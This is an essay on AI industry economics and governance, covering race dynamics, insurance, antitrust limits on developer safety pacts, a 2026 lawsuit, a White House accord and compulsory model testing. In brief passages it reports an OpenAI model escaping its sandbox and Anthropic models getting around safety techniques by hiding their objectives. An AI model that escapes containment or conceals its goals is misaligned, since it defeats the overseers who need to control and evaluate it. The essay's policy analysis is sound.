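Insurance would cover little of a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one, and that its own current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance also did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) describes a wider withdrawal of insurers from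 AI.

Insurance has mixed effects on safety. An uninsured company pays more of the cost of its own accidents, up to the limit of what it owns. But an insurer that charged careful developers less would give them a reason to be safer, and would itself have a reason to inspect them.

AI developers also have no equivalent of deposit insurance. In the bank example, gambling was profitable only because an insurer repaid the depositors after a failure. People who invest in an AI developer have no such guarantee, so they have reason to object if it gambles with their money, but much less reason if it gambles with the safety of outsiders, who bear the losses without having agreed to the risk.

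Owners and lenders might still expect the government to rescue a large developer. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its collapse would hurt the companies building that capacity. A government might also rescue a developer to keep an important technology out of foreign hands. But a rescue that protected suppliers could leave shareholders with nothing, and so could nationalisation, another risk Nolan found in the S-1. There is too little evidence about investors' expectations to say whether hopes of a rescue already encourage risk-taking.

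The people who control a developer may also care about more than the owners' losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects. A trust with no financial stake can appoint most of its directors, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This structure lets managers be more careful than shareholders would like, but it doesn't force them to be.

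### Do developers' losses resemble an airline's thin margins?

Small airlines seem to have more accidents after unprofitable years, probably because they have less money for maintenance and training. Anthropic does not have that problem at present, since it has plenty of cash and its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts look much worse. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, according to figures leaked to the press and included in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But an airline loses money when fares don't cover the cost of flying, whereas an AI developer can lose money because investors are paying it to grow. The developer can afford safety staff and tests as long as investors keep paying.

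The danger comes from a developer's need to keep its investors. An investor who expects most of the profit to go to the leading company may withdraw if a rival pulls ahead, so a delay for safety can threaten the developer's funding. Large spending commitments add to this pressure. Anthropic's commitments of $800 billion are about 12 times its annual revenue, if every quarter matched the third quarter's $16.8 billion. The company can honour them only if it keeps growing quickly, and a sharp slowdown could leave it like an airline with too many leased aircraft. Google and Meta are less exposed because they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits.

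Anthropic's behaviour shortly after it listed its shares counts somewhat against the idea that investors prevent caution. On November 30, it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, had followed embarrassing incidents. But six weeks is a short delay for a company with so much cash, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if money ran short.

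### Which faults do customers punish?

Competition improves safety when customers can recognise a dangerous product and switch to another. This holds for many ordinary faults in AI systems. A business will notice if a model invents facts, leaks confidential documents or deletes files, and it can usually move to another developer. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists reliability and security among the challenges to wider adoption of AI, so developers can probably win customers by fixing these faults.

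A developer sometimes loses customers when its product harms outsiders. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, told investors that Grok's ability to make exploitative images of people without their consent might cause "user or advertiser backlash". The people in such images may never have used Grok, but advertisers do not want their ads to appear beside those images. Developers face this pressure only when the harm is visible and embarrassing. Customers cannot tell whether a model would help an expert build a weapon, so they cannot reward a company that prevents it.

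Amodei has long hoped to get AI companies to compete on safety. In September 2026, however, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers also needed to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom that made the risks worse.

### Dafoe's answer to the claim that safety sells

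Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, wrote that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. In an online exchange with him, a reader objected that parents pay more for safe baby products and that car makers advertise their safety records. The reader argued that competition would endanger people mainly because an unsafe AI harms outsiders, and that AI safety would not be a big problem if such an AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

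Dafoe replied that the two were using the word "safety" differently. If safety helps a company win, competition encourages it, and it is hard to separate from performance. Dafoe therefore proposed using the word only for precautions that do not help a company win. Stronger competition leads companies to spend more on winning and less on everything else, including those precautions.

Dafoe also defined competitive pressure as the amount by which extra investment raises a company's chance of winning when its rivals' investment stays the same. Suppose a company can spend its last $1 billion either on a safety project that would save it $2 billion or on improving its model, which would raise its chance of winning a prize worth $100 billion. If the company is level with its rival, the improvement might raise that chance by 5 percentage points, worth $5 billion, so it skips the safety project.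 If it is far ahead or far behind, the improvement might add only half a point, worth $0.5 billion, so the safety project is the better use of the money.

In this example, the company neglects a danger to itself, so harm to outsiders is not the only problem. Dafoe accepted that such harm makes a race much worse, but argued that competitors may take excessive risks even when only they would suffer. Making a developer pay for the harm it does to others would therefore address the reader's concern, but the developer could still take too many risks with its own future to win.

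Dafoe's definition makes the claim partly true automatically, because it leaves out every precaution that competition rewards. The open question is how much of safety goes unrewarded. For cars, that part was once larger than the reader's examples suggest. Another participant pointed out that manufacturers took decades to make seat belts standard, and the reader replied that only 2 percent of Ford's customers had paid $27 for them when they were optional. For AI, training a model to follow instructions helps sell it, but checking whether it hides its objectives mostly does not.

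### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also benefit from being first, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make a drug maker bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. A company that rushes a trial may also fail to win approval and so gain nothing by rushing.

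AI developers face weaker versions of all four. Customers punish some faults but not others, courts have little experience of harm from AI, and developers have loosened some of their voluntary policies. Askell and colleagues expected regulation to be difficult because it requires detailed technical knowledge and companies can move to countries with looser rules. They also warned that liability and market forces may do little if a company makes a sudden leap in capability, since it could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could react. They argued that requiring precautions in advance would probably work better in that case than penalizing companies afterwards.

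Drug companies can patent a new medicine, but it is less clear how much an AI developer gains by being first. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that companies have less reason to neglect safety if being first is worth little. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public chatbot, but Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that by September 2026 Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game". That suggests an early lead in ordinary products does not last. A lead in using AI to improve AI might last longer, because each model would help to build the next, and developers now say they are pursuing this advantage.

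### What AI lacks: fixed prices, compulsory inspection and a long record of small accidents

No regulator sets AI prices the way Medicare and the NHS set prices for hospital treatment, so developers can compete on price as well as quality. Fixing prices would probably not prevent the worst dangers, because developers would still compete to give customers what they want, as New York's garages did by passing polluting cars in emissions tests.

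When American airlines began to compete on price, a government agency still certified and inspected them. Frontier AI developers in the United States do not yet have to pass a government safety test before they train or release a model. Some let outside organisations examine their work, and Amodei has compared this to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Outside evaluators invited by a developer cannot impose such penalties.

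Amodei has since called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety also improves. Testing by an agency would resemble aircraft certification, but testing by licensed organisations could resemble the testing at New York's garages or Gujarat's pollution audits if developers could choose and pay their own testers.

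Aviation also became safer because investigators could study many accidents and apply the lessons to similar aircraft. AI has had small accidents too, such as the escape of an OpenAI model that led to the Hugging Face incident, and developers have strengthened their safeguards in response. But these lessons may stop applying sooner. Airlines flew the same Boeing 727s for decades, while developers now replace their models within months, and a new model can fail in ways an older one could not. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

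A good record so far is also weak evidence of safety when the main danger is a rare catastrophe. If AI had a 2 percent chance of causing one each year, the chance of going 30 years without one would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. An airline regulator that waits for evidence from crashes can still protect future passengers, but waiting fails if the first disaster is too large to recover from.

### The mechanisms compared

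| Mechanism | Condition in its original industry | Does the condition hold for AI developers? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter value | Owners lose large future profits if a gamble fails, and keep them if they are careful | Partly. The profits at stake are huge, but a rival's disaster or a faster rival could take them anyway | High on the stakes, low on the overall effect |
| Limited liability | Harm can exceed what the owners stand to lose | Yes, for catastrophes. Less so for smaller disasters | High |
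| Deposit insurance or rescue | Someone else repays the people who fund the gamble | No insurance exists. Some investors may expect a rescue | High on insurance, low on rescue |
| Financial pressure | Low profits leave too little money for safety | Not now at Anthropic. Elsewhere it depends on whether investors keep paying | Moderate |
| Customer reward | Customers can see danger and switch | Yes, for errors and leaks. Mostly no, for harm to outsiders | High |
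| First-arrival prize | Finishing first brings a lasting reward | Uncertain for ordinary products, more plausible for AI that improves AI | Low |
| Fixed price | A regulator sets a price above cost, and customers respond to quality | No | High |
| Inspection | Companies must pass, and inspectors do not depend on them | No. Testing is mostly voluntary | High |
| Learning from small accidents | Accidents are frequent, and the lessons apply to later products | Partly. Incidents occur, but models change quickly and a catastrophe may come without warning | Moderate |

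## Would fewer AI developers, or agreements between them, make AI safer?

Fewer AI developers would probably race less, but the public would then depend on the judgment of one or two companies. An agreement between rivals could slow the race without a merger, although a private pact to delay development might well break American antitrust law. Compulsory testing avoids that legal problem, but companies could still race to reach the test first.

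### The case for fewer developers

The industry may consolidate regardless of what governments prefer. Training a leading AI model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little, so the largest company has the lowest average cost. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, therefore think the market tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They argue that if competition leads developers to neglect safety, a monopoly run by a responsible developer would be preferable because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. A few developers are also easier to monitor than many.

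Models of the race mostly agree. In Gan's, for example, the risk of catastrophe generally rises with the number of companies.

But the effect of consolidation depends on how a failure causes harm. Suppose an industry has either one developer or five of equal size, and each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year.

| | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
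| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that every customer suffers a failure in the same year | 1% | Almost zero |
| Average share of customers affected | 1% | 1% |

Having fewer developers is safer if the danger is a system escaping human control, because one escape may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But if a faulty system gives hospitals and banks wrong answers, society copes much better when four-fifths of them use a different developer's system. The number of developers matters less in both cases if they use similar methods and tend to fail together.

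### What a monopoly would cost

A developer without rivals could charge more and would have less reason to improve its product, including its privacy safeguards. Vipra and Korinek also warn that products other companies build on the dominant model would inherit any bias or error in it. An attacker who tampered with the model's training data could affect much of the economy at once, and the developer could ruin a business by cutting off its access to the model.

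Monopoly profits could also pay for faster development. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a small number of well-funded firms spend some of their extra resources on safety, so more money does not necessarily increase the danger. But that result depends on the firms choosing to spend on safety, and a merger does not ensure that the more careful company ends up in charge.

A sole supplier might also become too important to close. The threat of losing a charter restrains bankers only if they believe regulators would carry it out, and a government could hardly shut down a model that its hospitals, banks and army relied on. Such a company would also have more to gain from influencing its regulators. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to newcomers, regulate the leading developers like public utilities, and break them up only as a last resort.

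Others want many more competitors. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, compares a concentrated AI industry to Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph. In the 1880s, sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England. Frazier argues that customers would choose the safer of two equally capable models if they had good information and several models to choose from. Governments could encourage entry by opening up public data, building shared computing clusters and funding joint research into alignment.

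Frazier concedes that many leading developers may make it more likely that someone loses control of a model or lets it be stolen. He accepts that risk because he regards stagnation under a monopoly as certain. The telegraph is good evidence about prices and poor service, but it is weaker evidence about this risk, because a neglected telegraph line did not endanger millions of people who had never used it. Customers' preference for safe products also does little to reduce dangers they cannot see.

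### What antitrust law allows

Companies could instead stay separate and agree to be careful. The main American law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge agreements between companies in two main ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

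Courts would probably judge a joint safety standard or testing programme under the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks most such work would be lawful. A pact to stop training or delay releases looks more like a restriction of output. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

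| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor says so | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
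| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

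Even the rule of reason might not help companies that slow down to protect outsiders. In the 1978 engineers' case, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether price competition made buildings more dangerous. If courts apply that reasoning to AI, they may not count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit, because it does not benefit competition.

Companies also lack official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were still working on a replacement. The old guidelines had a "safety zone" for partners with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, which would be of little use to the leading AI developers. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to create safe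 harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. New guidelines would only partly protect companies, however, because customers and state governments can bring their own lawsuits.

It is hard to tell how much safety work this uncertainty prevents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage tests of unreleased models, where a warning would be more useful. Commercial secrecy could also explain why the companies left those models out. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies can already cooperate more than the debate suggests.

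### Amodei's proposal and the subscribers' lawsuit

The legal question became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower growth in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to allow them through a narrow antitrust waiver. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. By September 15, OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

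On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down largely through their public exchange on September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

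The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case therefore depends on proving an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have declined to treat rivals' tacit coordination as an agreement, so several executives praising the same essay may not be enough to prove one. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026.

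FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for regulation while seeking permission to agree among themselves to limit development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Karpf agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial racing is harmful, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

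A slowdown could protect the leader's position, but that does not show the proposal is insincere or harmful. In Gan's model, the common rule that sharply cuts the risk of catastrophe is also the one that maximises the companies' combined payoff, so a sincere developer and a cynical one could ask for the same waiver. Their motives matter less than what the waiver would let them do. Gan thinks a limit on research can be distinguished from an agreement on prices or sales, but the model does not include customers, so it cannot show that a waiver would be harmless to them.

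The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption and published a selection of unsigned answers in November. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from trading competition for safety. At least one was open to an exemption, and one opponent wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead. The Chamber did not publish a count, so the answers show the range of views better than how common each was.

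### The White House accord

The government chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with executives from six companies: Nvidia, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that each company should have:

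- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. If companies choose and pay the outside auditors, those auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards,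 which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits can reduce the danger only by getting companies to do more or better safety work, and in the model companies respond to lower danger by racing faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent.

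Spending more on safety has a similar limit. If every company devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the probability would be 54 percent in a race but only 4 percent under a common rule on speed. These figures depend on the very high starting risk in Gan's model, and Gan does not measure how well the accord's controls would work. Gan's model also leaves out a direct way the controls could slow development. A board committee that learned of a dangerous AI model could stop its training, much as OpenAI stopped some of its own training in August and September.

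### What a compulsory test could do

Governments could also supervise AI developers without changing how many there are. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as the FAA requires of aircraft.

The earlier ferry example shows how a compulsory test helps in a race. A month of testing saved the company $400,000 in accidents but cost it $850,000, of which $800,000 came from the risk that its rival would open first. If a regulator requires both companies to spend a month on the test, testing puts neither behind, and the cost to each falls to $50,000, well below the $400,000 it saves. But the requirement helps only with the kinds of safety the test covers. Suppose another month of crew training, which the regulator does not check, would also save $400,000. That month still costs $850,000, so a company racing its rival skips it.

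American airlines are the most encouraging precedent, because accident rates were much lower after Congress deregulated fares and routes while keeping the safety rules. But the FAA's oversight weakened when its staff shrank, and Boeing employees did some of the FAA's work when it certified the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would need enough skilled staff to find problems that a developer had missed or chosen not to report.

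The timing of the test matters more for AI than for aircraft, because an AI model can do damage before its developer releases it, as OpenAI found when an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A test just before release would be too late to prevent such damage, so the model would have to be tested before its developer trains it further or uses it to build the next one.

The United States has only a voluntary review of AI models before release. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the industry objected, PPC Land reports. A company that refuses the review can gain a month on a rival that accepts it. Even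 if every company took part, new models could appear as often as before, each a month later.

A test would slow development if developers had to pass it before starting to train a more capable model. Companies could still rush to prepare for the test, but none could continue until it had shown that its current model was safe enough. A law could make this a common rule for every company without an antitrust exemption. The regulator would have to monitor each company's use of computing power, because a company that secretly broke the rule would gain an advantage over those that followed it.

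David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objects that a testing agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits (Fortune (2026)). More testers could shorten the queues, but the objection about China is harder to answer. An American rule stops American companies from losing ground to each other during a delay, but not from losing ground to Chinese companies. Unless China accepts a similar limit, the case for a long delay is weaker the closer Chinese developers are to American ones.
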